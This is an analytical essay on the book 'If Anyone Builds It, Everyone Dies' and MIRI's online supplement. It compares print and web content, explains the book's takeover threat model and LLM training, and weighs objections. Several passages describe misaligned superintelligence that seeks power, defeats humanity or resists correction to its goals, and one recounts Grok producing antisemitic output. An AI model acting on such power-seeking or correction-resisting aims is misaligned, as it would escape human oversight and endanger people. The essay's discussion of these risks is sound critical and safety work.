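# The Printed Text and the Online Supplement of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

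## What are the book and its online supplement?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a short book for general readers by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It is about superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such an AI, if built with anything like today's methods, would kill everyone on Earth, and that governments should therefore stop attempts to build it. A code at the end of each chapter links to the online supplement, a free website where MIRI answers objections, adds technical background and offers a draft treaty. Readers who follow the codes therefore see much more support for the book's conclusion than those who read only the book, and reviewers have disagreed about whether the book provides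 enough on its own.

### The authors and MIRI

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 and was one of the first people to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue what its makers or people in general want. He has written about it for more than twenty years, much of that time on blogs. Soares, MIRI's president, began working on alignment over a decade ago, after jobs at Microsoft and Google. MIRI's *Media Kit* lists his technical work on how an AI might learn values, on decision theory, and on why AIs smarter than people would have incentives to seek power.

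MIRI began with nearly the opposite aim. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, writes that Yudkowsky and his co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked into the matter and decided that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people concerned with threats to humanity's survival. It took up theoretical research on reasoning and agency in 2013 and a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this last push had "largely failed". In its fundraising appeal five years later, MIRI (2025) described the whole period to about 2022 as technical research on building smarter-than-human AI without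 catastrophe, which is simpler than Bourgon's account and omits the early aim of building it as fast as possible.

MIRI turned to public warning in 2023. It had lost most of its hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. The public was also more receptive to the warnings than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* that March, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, drew more traffic than any other page on the magazine's site for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI's first objective became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Public communication would support that objective,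 and research became a lower priority.

Bourgon thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us" but more likely to do so than any other plan he knew of. A footnote to his post records a dissent from someone within MIRI, who thought that its real advantage lay in research and that technical arguments aimed at regulators, government advisers and the AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

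The book is the largest product of the new strategy. MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* reports 18 months of mostly unseen work on it. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, but MIRI reports that producing and promoting it cost far more than it earned, and says its purpose was to raise an alarm rather than make money.

### The argument in outline

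The argument starts from the way companies make AI systems: they grow them and do not design them. A chatbot is a neural network, in essence a list of hundreds of billions of numbers or more, called weights, together with simple rules for combining those numbers with whatever a user types. The weights start out random. In the first stage of training, a computer feeds the network a stretch of text, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and a formula turns the gap between those guesses and the real next word into an error score, L. Calculus then gives, for each weight w, the slope ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the error would rise if that weight rose a little. The computer nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the error:

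new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. The computer repeats this process with more text an enormous number of times. This is gradient descent, a training method that adjusts a model's numbers slightly at each step so that its outputs score better. Later stages of training score whole answers or finished tasks instead of single words, but they still adjust the weights in small steps towards a better score. Engineers write the training procedure, but nobody chooses the weights, and researchers can so far explain only fragments of what the weights do. So when a model threatens a journalist, its makers cannot fix the problem by finding and deleting a faulty line of code. MIRI's *Grown, Not Crafted*, the supplement's page for chapter 2, argues that AIs break many of the usual assumptions about machines, even though they run as code on computers.

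An AI that comes about in this way has aims that nobody chose. Training rewards success, and a system that keeps working towards a goal when it meets an obstacle succeeds more often than one that gives up, so training favours goal-seeking. It does not determine which goals the system seeks, because the score depends on what the system does, and many different aims can lead to the same good behaviour during training. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, and it produced people who like sweet things for their own sake and who invented artificial sweeteners and contraception.

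Those aims would leave no room for us. Yudkowsky and Soares think that almost any goal goes better with more energy and raw material, and that keeping people alive is very rarely the most efficient way to get what an AI might want. They do not predict malice. *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's critical review in Asterisk, quotes the line that made this idea famous long before the book: "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else."

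*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. Someone who plays the chess program Stockfish cannot say which moves will beat them but can be quite sure they will lose, and the book argues that humanity would be in the same position. It tells one story of how the conflict might go, presented as a possible scenario and not a forecast.

Nobody has a working plan to prevent this. The authors compare current alignment work to alchemy, because people try things and some seem to help, but no one has the underlying theory. Engineers in most fields learn from their disasters, but a serious mistake with a superintelligence would leave no one alive to learn from it.

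So the authors call for an international ban on work towards superintelligence. Nobody could hold more than eight advanced AI chips outside international monitoring, and military force could be used as a last resort against a data centre that defied the ban. Work on narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could perhaps continue.

The book's main claim is more qualified than its title. It applies to a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI, so one built by a quite different method that its makers really understood would not refute it. Even with these conditions, the claim depends on many steps of reasoning, all of which have to be right. The reviewers at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, call the central thesis unproven because it depends on three open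 questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

Most of this reasoning is also older than the AI systems it now describes. Collier traces the basic story to mailing lists, papers and blogs, mostly from 2005 to 2008, and finds it again in roughly the first two thirds of the book. The authors would partly agree. In his May 2025 announcement, *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares warned regular readers of his and Yudkowsky's work that the content would not shock them, but promised a better statement of the arguments than the two had managed before.

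### The printed book

Little, Brown and Company published the American edition, subtitled *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, on 16 September 2025. The British edition followed two days later with a milder subtitle, *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*. Soares said the book was about 60,000 words long and intended for a broad audience. The American hardback has 259 numbered pages, including 17 pages of references and an index. Its fourteen chapters fall into three parts, with an introduction called "Hard Calls and Easy Calls" before them and closing words after.

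| Part | Chapters |
|---|---|
| Nonhuman Minds | 1. Humanity's Special Power; 2. Grown, Not Crafted; 3. Learning to Want; 4. You Don't Get What You Train For; 5. Its Favorite Things; 6. We'd Lose |
| One Extinction Scenario | 7. Realization; 8. Expansion; 9. Ascension; and a coda |
| Facing the Challenge | 10. A Cursed Problem; 11. An Alchemy, Not a Science; 12. "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist"; 13. Shut It Down; 14. Where There's Life, There's Hope |

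The first part presents the case that superintelligence would be lethal, from how AIs are grown to how humanity would lose a conflict with them. The middle part is a story. The last part covers the lack of a plan and the demand for a halt. Its five chapters deal with the engineering problem, the state of the research, the behaviour of companies and politicians, and an international ban.

### The online supplement

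The website is older than the supplement. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, built it, and in May 2025 it was a place to preorder the book. MIRI's communications team assembled the pages that now accompany the chapters. In the credits, MIRI singles out two staff members, Mitch and Rob. It also thanks its Technical Governance Team, which works on how governments could bring about and enforce a halt, for help with the draft treaty. MIRI put the treaty on the site to coincide with the book's release. The other pages most likely went live at about the same time, since the first copies contained codes that linked to them.

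The supplement follows the order of the book, with a page for the introduction and one for each chapter. MIRI's *Humanity's Special Power*, the page for chapter 1, is typical. It first lists a few questions that it leaves to the printed chapter, such as whether machines can become smarter than humans and whether intelligence has a practical ceiling. It then gives short answers to other common questions, followed by extended discussions, which are longer essays on background or detail. MIRI's *We'd Lose*, the page for chapter 6, discusses the technologies that an advanced AI might realistically develop. MIRI's *I Don't Want to Be Alarmist*, the page for chapter 12, discusses, among other topics, the objection that no one will ever be able to prove a superintelligence safe, so people must accept some risk. Readers who cannot find their question can submit it through a form, and MIRI can add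 answers at any time.

Nobody seems to have published a word count for the finished supplement. While the team was still writing it, MIRI expected it to have between 150,000 and 300,000 words, or two and a half to five times as many as the book. The book has 60,000 words over the 235 pages before the references, or about 255 per page. At that density, the supplement would fill roughly 600 to 1,200 pages, though the true figure could lie outside this range because the estimate relies on MIRI's forecast.

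Few people will read the whole supplement. MIRI's *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, the page for the introduction, advises readers to look up a particular question, objection or curiosity rather than read from end to end. It also says that the authors wrote the book "to stand on its own and to cover the entire core argument". Some translations may appear without links to the supplement. Before publication, MIRI was looking for translators into eight languages, including Italian and Vietnamese, and warned that it might leave the supplement untranslated in some of them. Foreign-language publishers will not print codes that lead to a website in English.

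## How was the material divided between print and web?

Yudkowsky and Soares put the entire core argument in the book and used the online supplement for background and details that "weren't essential to the book", as they write on the supplement's page for the introduction. They also recommend the supplement for questions and objections that the book "couldn't do justice to".

Those two descriptions don't quite match. Readers won't miss an inessential detail, but an objection that a book couldn't do justice to may have needed more room. The rule also depends on what counts as part of an argument. An author can print every step and still leave out the reply to an objection, since the reply isn't a step, but a reader who believes the objection won't accept the argument past that point.

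### What the chapter pages leave to the book

The rule is fairly easy to check because the online pages for chapters 1 to 6 and 10 to 13 each list the questions that MIRI leaves to the book, 36 in total. Chapters 7 to 9, which tell the story of an AI takeover, share a single page, MIRI's *Resources for Part II*, which has no such list. Chapter 14 has no online discussion of its own, only links for people who want to act on the problem, but MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 13* includes two questions that MIRI leaves to that final chapter.

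The first column of the table follows MIRI's lists of questions answered in the book. The second gives examples of questions that MIRI answers online and does not list as answered in the book, although the book may touch on some of them. Topics in the third column appear in both places, usually because an online answer discusses something from the printed chapter. An asterisk marks a question that MIRI lists as answered in the book but also answers online, in the same or nearly the same form.

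| Chapter | Answered in print | Answered only online | Treated in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What intelligence is; whether machines can become smarter than humans; whether intelligence has a practical ceiling | Whether machines will become conscious | No clear case |
| 2 | How AIs grow; what gradient descent is; how different from us AIs can be | Whether AIs are "just math"; whether chatbots' false statements show that AI is weak; whether data, power or money will run out | Gradient descent: how it works (print) and why it matters (online) |
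| 3 | How a machine could come to want things; the evidence that AIs can; whether more advanced AIs must | Whether AIs will have humanlike emotions | Predicting an AI by asking what behaviour would succeed |
| 4 | What AIs will want; why training an AI to be helpful could give it other wants; how gradient descent differs from natural selection; why strange preferences matter | Further questions about why it is hard to make AIs nice | Whether an AI would have humanlike drives such as curiosity |
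| 5 | Why an AI would wipe us out; whether it would discover that it should help us; whether it would trade with us or leave us alone; whether something smarter would be a worthy replacement | Whether AIs would care about us at least a little; whether the authors care about any beings other than humans | Whether an AI would keep humans because they are useful |
| 6 | How AI could win a fight; whether the technology involved is impossible; how long an AI would need to gain a decisive advantage | Whether we could pull the plug, keep the AI in a box, or enhance humans to keep pace | How an AI inside a computer could threaten us* |
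| 7–9 | The story of an AI called Sable and its maker, Galvanic | Why the authors chose this setup, a single leading AI and this ending | The warning that the story is not a prediction |
| 10 | What makes an engineering problem hard; how to behave when facing a hard one | Scenarios that might make the problem easier | Comparisons with hard problems from history |
| 11 | How ready the companies are; what research into reading AI minds can offer | Whether we will muddle through; whether partial alignment is enough; whether government involvement will help | Whether AI could solve alignment for us*; plans for "truth-seeking" or "submissive" AI |
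| 12 | How scientists, engineers and policymakers talk about the danger; the benefits that people hope will outweigh it | Whether we must accept some risk because nobody can prove a superintelligence safe | How AI companies behave |
| 13 | Why a ban must be global; whether humanity can cooperate on that scale; which policies could work | Whether small disasters will warn us first; whether some countries would refuse; whether monitoring can last forever | How many advanced AI chips people may own |
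| 14 | What readers can do to help | Links for taking action | Whether it is too late* |

### Steps in print, objections online

Read in order, the questions in the first column nearly outline the argument, from what intelligence is, through how AIs grow and what they will want, to why an AI would kill us and how it would win. Most of the online questions are ones a reader would ask after following one of those steps but not believing it. Six of the seven online questions MIRI lists for chapter 6 begin with "can", "won't" or "wouldn't", and the seventh is the one MIRI had already assigned to the book.

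The lists are MIRI's own account of what the book contains, but an outside reader supports it for chapter 3. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 3* leaves it to the book to explain how a machine could come to "want" something. Here, a machine "wants" an outcome if it behaves as though it does, steering towards that outcome and adapting when things change. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, describes a "subtle argument" on this subject in the printed chapter.

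Some objections did get into print. Four of the five questions that MIRI leaves to chapter 5 are objections, including the hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover that the right thing to do is to help us all flourish. The authors seem to have printed an answer when the objection, if correct, would have defeated the book's argument. For example, if superintelligent AIs did become good by thinking hard enough, the fight described in chapter 6 would not happen.

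By that test, a few of the online answers look misplaced. Humanity might not lose if developers could keep a superintelligence in a box, cut off from the world, or switch it off. MIRI covers these two ideas online, in about six and two minutes of reading respectively, and lists neither as a question for the book. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the printed chapter covers both in general terms, since someone guarding a box is in much the same position as someone playing Stockfish. That reasoning seems fair, but readers have to make the connection themselves.

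MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 5* is harder to square with the rule. In introducing the online answers, MIRI describes two points as "relatively central": humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount. The first is in the book's argument as well. MIRI's *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an extended discussion, goes back to the example of Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of AI research who believed that an AI with a taste for simplicity would love humans because we are so good at simplifying things. The second point can't be a minor detail, since an AI that cared about us slightly might spare us at little cost to itself. MIRI gives it an answer of its own online, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*

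The rule works well for consciousness. The book's argument does not depend on whether AIs are conscious. MIRI's best guess is that most AIs smarter than humans would not be, and it explains why in a short answer for chapter 1 and at more length in *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, an extended discussion for chapter 5. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?* compares a machine that thinks without awareness to a submarine, which moves through water without swimming. Such a machine could steer the world as effectively as a conscious one and would be just as dangerous.

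The division is also clean in one part of chapter 11. Some AI companies hope to have AIs solve the alignment problem for them. MIRI's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* refers readers to pages 188 to 192 of the first American printing for one main argument against this plan. It then adds what it calls a secondary argument, that people could not tell a correct solution from a wrong one. This follows the stated rule of putting the main point in print and the supporting point online. However, it does not match MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 11*, which lists the plan among the questions that readers must look up in the book.

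MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 4* skips four questions because, in MIRI's words, the chapter covers them "implicitly". One of them is how gradient descent differs from natural selection. Readers who already know what to look for may find an implicit answer in the chapter. But the book relies heavily on the comparison when it argues that training will produce aims nobody intended, so a reader who doubts the comparison has good reason to want an explicit answer.

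The online answers far outnumber the printed ones. For chapters 2, 6 and 13, MIRI leaves twelve questions to the book and gives 35 short answers online, not counting the extended discussions. By MIRI's listed reading times, the chapter 13 answer on whether there will be warning shots (smaller disasters that alert the world in time) takes 14 minutes, and the chapter 2 answer on whether experts understand what goes on inside AIs takes 12. All 35 together take about two hours and twenty minutes. At 200 to 250 words a minute, that is 28,000 to 35,000 words, or roughly half the length of the whole book, for three of its fourteen chapters.

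### What "moved online" can mean

There is little evidence that this material was in the manuscript before it went online. Soon after publication, a MIRI staff member wrote that the last part of the book would have been better with more input from the Technical Governance Team and with more detailed plans, "which ended up in the online resources instead". According to the same person, Soares made most of the final decisions about the book's contents. Someone inside MIRI therefore saw the detailed plans as a possible part of the book, but "ended up" could describe either plans that Soares cut from a draft or plans that nobody ever tried to include.

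The draft treaty looks more like a separate project than a chapter cut from the book. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given shortly before the book came out, a MIRI researcher presented a treaty text as work in progress by a group of colleagues and said a paper on the subject was coming. The speaker mentioned the forthcoming book when explaining the motivation for a treaty. The group might still have offered a shorter version for the printed book.

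The story in the middle of the book is a similar case. On the online page for Part II, the authors say that a longer book would have explored several scenarios, but they don't say that they wrote any of the others. Online, they explain the scenario they printed, including why Galvanic is fairly careful (to give Sable a challenge) and why it isn't careful enough (partly because that is realistic).

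The division is explicit in chapter 5. The book mentions that its authors have heard a long list of "hopes and copes" about how superintelligence might benefit humanity despite everything in chapter 4. The online page summarises the items on that list and responds to them, so readers who want the full set of replies have to go to the website. Here the supplement finishes a discussion that the book began, rather than holding a digression cut from it.

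Other online material covers events that happened after the book was finalised. The book criticises a plan by Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, to make AI safe by making it "truth-seeking". After the text was final, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk tried changing the instructions that Grok receives before each user's message, and complained that the deeper problem was in the underlying model. MIRI presents this online as a failure for the reason the book had given, that nobody knows how to put exact desires into an AI.

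This example carries some weight because Yudkowsky and Soares committed themselves to the prediction before the trouble at xAI, and no later edit to the website can make the printed wording more precise. But they chose the example themselves, and the prediction was broad enough for many kinds of misbehaviour to confirm it. The example also concerns a chatbot that said vile things after its makers loosened its instructions, which is rather different from a superintelligence pursuing its own aims.

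For most of the supplement, nobody outside the project can tell which of these histories applies. The answer about keeping an AI in a box, for instance, might be a section that the authors cut, or MIRI's staff might have written it from scratch for the website. The credits thank the communications team for having "assembled" the resources, which could mean either. A passage can be dated only if it mentions a recent event, as the page with the Grok story does, and most of that page's argument against letting AIs solve alignment could have been written at any time. Finding out more would require the drafts of the manuscript, which MIRI does not seem to have published.

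### A fixed text and a changing one

MIRI can correct mistakes on the website in a few minutes and add examples as they happen, while a mistake in the book stays in every copy already sold. Someone who worked on the website wrote after the release that they expected to have some control over how it developed and had ideas for making it really good.

The book and its online supplement give different limits for unmonitored AI chips. The book's limit is eight, while MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* starts monitoring above the computing power of sixteen H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost around $500,000 in 2025. A footnote explains that this is twice the limit the book gives as clearly safe, and that the higher limit is "likely still safe for some time yet". The two limits are compatible, because a limit can be clearly safe without being the highest safe one, and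 MIRI describes the treaty's numbers as best guesses that need more study. But someone who has read only the book will think Yudkowsky and Soares want a limit of eight, and a critic who calls eight absurdly strict is attacking a number that the draft treaty doesn't use.

The website can change, which causes other problems for critics. If a reviewer correctly complains that an answer is missing and MIRI later adds it, a reader might find it and conclude that the reviewer hadn't bothered to look. MIRI could also improve a weak answer after a critic had quoted it, and the quotation would then look like a distortion.

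There is little sign so far that the online text has been changed since it was published. Copies of the chapter 5 page from 17 September 2025, the day after the American release, and from 17 December have the same text, including a sentence about hopes that "superintelligence might benefit humanity" that is missing the word "how". The introduction page is the same in copies from 2 November and 17 December 2025, and the opening questions for chapter 11 are the same in copies from 19 June and 25 August 2026. The one possible edit is to the title of the treaty, which was "A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations" in December 2025 but appears without the word "Tentative" in the chapter 13 list from June 2026. MIRI may have become more confident in the draft, or it may have wanted a shorter label for the list.

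These comparisons cover the opening pages and parts of the lists of questions. MIRI would have most reason to change the answers themselves, and matching introductions can't rule out revisions to them, so anyone who quotes an online answer should keep a dated copy. For the book, the edition and page number are enough.

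## What does the website add to the case that superintelligence would kill us?

Most of the online material for chapters 1 to 9 explains or defends steps that the book already takes. People who read only the book miss a detailed account of how a language model works, many replies to objections and some admissions about what nobody understands, but they can still follow the argument. The material for chapter 5 is an exception. The conclusion that everyone dies depends on the claim that the AI won't care about people even slightly. MIRI defends this claim at length online, but the defence supports a weaker conclusion than the book's title.

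### Intelligence and generality

A reader who thinks "smarter" has no clear meaning will object to the book before its argument begins. Chapter 1 of the printed book explains what intelligence is and whether machines can have more of it than we do. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict the world and to steer it, which means acting in ways that bring about a chosen result.

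MIRI's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* adds some mathematics about how AI developers score predictions. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the true answer. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to a blue sky and, if the sky is blue, 90% to a dry day. The probability of both is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and log 0.8 + log 0.9 = log 0.72, so if both happen, the forecaster gets the same total whether we ask one question or two. Theorists knew the case for this rule long before ChatGPT. The mathematics is background, and MIRI tells readers they can judge the book without it.

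MIRI's *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, one of the online answers for chapter 1, addresses the objection that intelligence is a bundle of separate skills, so ranking minds makes no more sense than ranking a composer against a novelist. It accepts this for two people who are each better at one thing, but says that if one of them is better at two thousand things, it becomes silly to insist that they are level. The book needs only the claim that AIs will overtake us at skills of great practical importance, not a single scale for ChatGPT, humans and fruit flies. That seems a good answer to the objection that ranking minds is meaningless, though it assumes that AIs will overtake us.

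The other objection is that no intelligence is really general, including ours. MIRI's *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* starts by comparing humans with other animals. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale goes miles below the surface, but humans have built machines that fly faster and dive deeper. Evolution can't have given us special instincts for submarines or moon rockets, because our ancestors never had to deal with them. So we must have inherited some broader ability to learn and solve problems.

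MIRI then concedes that this ability has limits, since nobody can play chess as well as the best chess programs, and argues that generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not even play draughts. A variant of the method behind AlphaGo, a later program for the board game Go, also played record-breaking chess and did well at Atari video games. MIRI judges a system by how much it can learn, rather than how much it knows. In MIRI's example, Alice memorises the route to each shop in a new town, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere and could help design the streets of another town.

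The animal example is weakened by the fact that some of the versatility MIRI credits to our minds comes from our libraries and workshops. No single person worked out how to build a submarine from nothing. Thousands of people did it over centuries by writing down what they learned. The objection still fails, because a mouse couldn't use a library to build a submarine, and because AIs can also read what humans have written.

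MIRI also admits that there is no mature theory of generality and that it can't offer a formal definition. A note on the same page mentions one attempt, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2007. Their measure adds up how well an agent π does in every computable environment μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. Nobody can calculate K in general, so the formula is more useful for reasoning than for testing.

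Without an agreed measure, people can disagree about the same systems. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, warns that excellent results on one kind of task don't show broad ability and that odd mistakes don't rule it out. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who conclude that by reasonable standards some artificial systems are already generally intelligent. If they are right, MIRI's answer is easier to accept now than when the book came out, because readers no longer have to imagine a general AI to find the idea meaningful.

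### A language model, step by step

Chapter 2 of the printed book explains how gradient descent grows an AI and refers readers to the website for a fuller account. MIRI's *A Full Description of an LLM* gives that account using Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model (LLM) from Meta. When Yudkowsky and Soares began drafting the book in late 2024, Llama was among the largest and smartest models with freely downloadable weights and an exact design that was public. Most large models since then use only a fraction of their weights for each word, which makes them harder to explain.

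The model first breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and stores a list of 16,384 numbers for each one, so a passage of 1,000 tokens becomes a grid of 16.4 million numbers. Gradient descent set the numbers in these lists, along with all the model's other numbers, and nobody decided what any position in the lists should mean.

The grid then goes through 126 layers. In each one, the "attention" step lets every token collect information from the tokens before it. The model turns each token's list into 128 queries, 8 keys and 8 values, each 128 numbers long. A query works a little like a search. A query for the word "right", for example, might search for nearby words about directions or beliefs, to settle whether it means the opposite of left or of wrong.

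MIRI gives a small example with one query and two earlier tokens, A and B. The model multiplies the query by each key, position by position, and adds up the results:

- query (−1, 1, −2) with key A (1, 2, −1): −1 + 2 + 2 = 3
- query (−1, 1, −2) with key B (−2, 1, 1): 2 + 1 − 2 = 1

A matches better. To turn the matches into shares, MIRI raises 2 to each score, which gives 2³ = 8 and 2¹ = 2, or 80% and 20% of the total. (Real models use the number e, about 2.718, instead of 2.) The token then receives a blend of the two values:

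0.8 × (0, 3, 1, 2) + 0.2 × (2, −2, 0, 1) = (0.4, 2.0, 0.8, 1.8)

The model adds the result of attention to what it had before, so that no single step changes too much. A second step, the feed-forward network, expands each token's list from 16,384 numbers to 53,248, transforms it and shrinks it back to its original length. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into 128,256 probabilities, one for each token that could come next. A short program written by humans picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

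MIRI gives parameter counts for the dictionary and for one attention layer. Readers can work out the rest from the sizes on the same page and the usual design of such networks.

| Part of the model | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary of tokens | 128,256 × 16,384 | 2.1 billion |
| Attention | 126 × 570,425,344 | 71.9 billion |
| Feed-forward networks | 126 × 3 × 16,384 × 53,248 | 329.8 billion |
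| Final step to probabilities | 16,384 × 128,256 | 2.1 billion |
| Scaling between steps | 253 × 16,384 | 0.004 billion |
| Total | | 405.9 billion |

Most of the page's explanation covers attention, which holds less than a fifth of the model's parameters. The feed-forward networks hold about four fifths and get two short paragraphs. The page also makes two harmless mistakes. It undercounts the dictionary's parameters by 98,304, and it describes the scaling numbers as "lots and lots of parameters" when they make up about one in every 100,000.

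Running the model on 1,000 tokens takes about 810 trillion operations, with one multiplication and one addition for each parameter and token. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per token, because the computer also has to work out how each parameter affected the error. Training on 15.6 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 38 septillion operations (38 followed by 24 zeros). Soares took two minutes and four seconds to read out the first 32 numbers for the word "right". At that rate, the whole list would take more than seventeen hours, and reading it would teach him nothing about what "right" means in Llama.

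This technical explanation makes "grown" much more concrete than a general description can. Engineers chose only the number of layers, the widths and the order of the steps, and they don't always know why even those choices work. "GLU Variants Improve Transformer", which introduced this type of feed-forward network, compared several formulas to see which did best, and says "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

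The book's argument depends on the fact that nobody assigned meanings to Llama's numbers, not on the scale of the computation. A weather simulation also takes trillions of steps, but its makers know which number is the air pressure over Lisbon, while the meanings would be just as unassigned in a much smaller network than Llama. Not knowing what the numbers mean also doesn't show that the resulting aims will be dangerous. Breeders produced friendly dogs without reading a single gene, which is one reason Paul Christiano's objection that AI training resembles deliberate breeding more than natural selection has some force.

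### Nice behaviour and nice values

The printed chapter 4 argues that training an AI to be helpful can leave it wanting something else. Online, MIRI groups its further answers for that chapter under the question of why it isn't easy to make AIs nice. One of the online answers for chapter 5 is also relevant to this problem, and it starts with the AIs that already seem nice most of the time.

MIRI argues that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't therefore 95% nice. Suppose one chatbot cares whether people are better off after talking to it, and another cares about getting messages that sound grateful. In ordinary use they would behave almost identically, since the easiest way to get thanked is to help, so their makers would reward both. But an AI that could reshape the world could produce grateful messages in many other ways, most of which wouldn't involve any people. The difference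 between the two chatbots would show only once they had options they never had in training.

It follows that good behaviour now is some evidence, though weak, about what a far more capable system would do. Developers can test a model in thousands of very different situations, and each test rules out some bad aims that would have shown up there. The argument leaves open how many bad aims such testing would miss.

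The same answer covers an AI that ends up with only some of our values. In 2009, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that shared every human value except the love of novelty. It would find the best possible day and repeat it forever. MIRI doesn't think this is likely, because anyone skilled enough to get that close could probably avoid the mistake. But the example shows how much damage one missing value could do. A more realistic AI might have something like curiosity and something like a wish to conserve nature. It might keep a version of humanity edited to suit its own taste, as people who love wildlife might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children.

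In a long footnote, MIRI says that avoiding doom doesn't depend on engineers writing down the whole of human morality without an error. An AI's goal could in principle refer to people and to whatever they are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser. Engineers would then not have to list our values or fix them for all time. MIRI thinks humanity could one day achieve this, but not with AIs that are grown, and not in a race. It thinks it matters more in practice that an AI let people correct it when they find a mistake, even if the correction changes everything the AI would go on to do. This property is hard to preserve, because a system that is good at reaching its goals has a reason to prevent anyone from changing them.

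This caveat deserves more prominence than a footnote. It narrows the disagreement a good deal, because MIRI is then claiming that present methods can't reliably aim an AI at one fairly compact target, which researchers can at least try to test.

### Horses and symmetry

MIRI's *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, which a defender of the book later cited to a critic, responds to people who would settle for an AI with strange values as long as it left us alone. They reason that horses still exist even though cars replaced them. The article first points out that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. The same fall among eight billion people would mean more than six billion deaths, which would be the worst event in history.

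In this argument, the horses that survived did so because they were still useful for something or because somebody loved them. If people could buy artificial horses that were cheaper, more fun to ride and more affectionate, even fewer real ones would be left. People who share the world with a superintelligence would likewise have to be useful to it or have it care about them. We couldn't stay useful, because the AI could always get more out of our matter and energy by rearranging them, so our survival would depend on whether it cared about us. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an earlier forum post that gives the same reply, grants that an AI that really enjoyed having humans around wouldn't kill us, but calls producing one a big problem that nobody yet knows how to solve.

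The book makes the claim about usefulness with the example of Jürgen Schmidhuber and his simplicity-loving AI. On the website, MIRI applies the claim to a less appealing value, asking whether an AI that loved symmetry would keep us because our bodies are symmetrical. MIRI answers that the AI could arrange the same atoms more symmetrically. Even if it had an odd notion of symmetry that ranked humans very highly, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person alive or engineer improved ones. It would then store them in whatever way used the least space and energy, rather than let them run around.

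We treat animals in much this way. Farmers who wanted eggs and meat bred hens that lay faster and chickens with breasts so heavy that some can't walk, and many of them keep the birds in terrible conditions. The pressure for better treatment comes from people who care about the chickens themselves. Cattle are useful because we can't yet make beef cheaply without them, and several start-ups are working on that. MIRI argues that "truth" or "beauty" would protect us no better than symmetry would, though they sound nicer.

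People can trade profitably with a partner who is better at everything, because each side can specialise in what it does relatively well. An economist might reply with this argument, but it assumes that the partners respect each other's property. It doesn't show that a far stronger partner would keep trading when it could take our land and energy for itself. The printed chapter also answers this point in its discussion of trade. The horses page is best seen as a short answer to an objection, and it works, but it depends entirely on its last step.

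### Would an AI care even slightly?

Chapter 5 of the printed book prepares readers for that last step with a parable about aliens who have strong opinions about the stones in their nests. The parable illustrates that minds can care deeply about things that seem pointless to us. A natural response is that humans care a little about almost everything, including pandas and old steam engines, so an AI trained on human writing might care a little about us.

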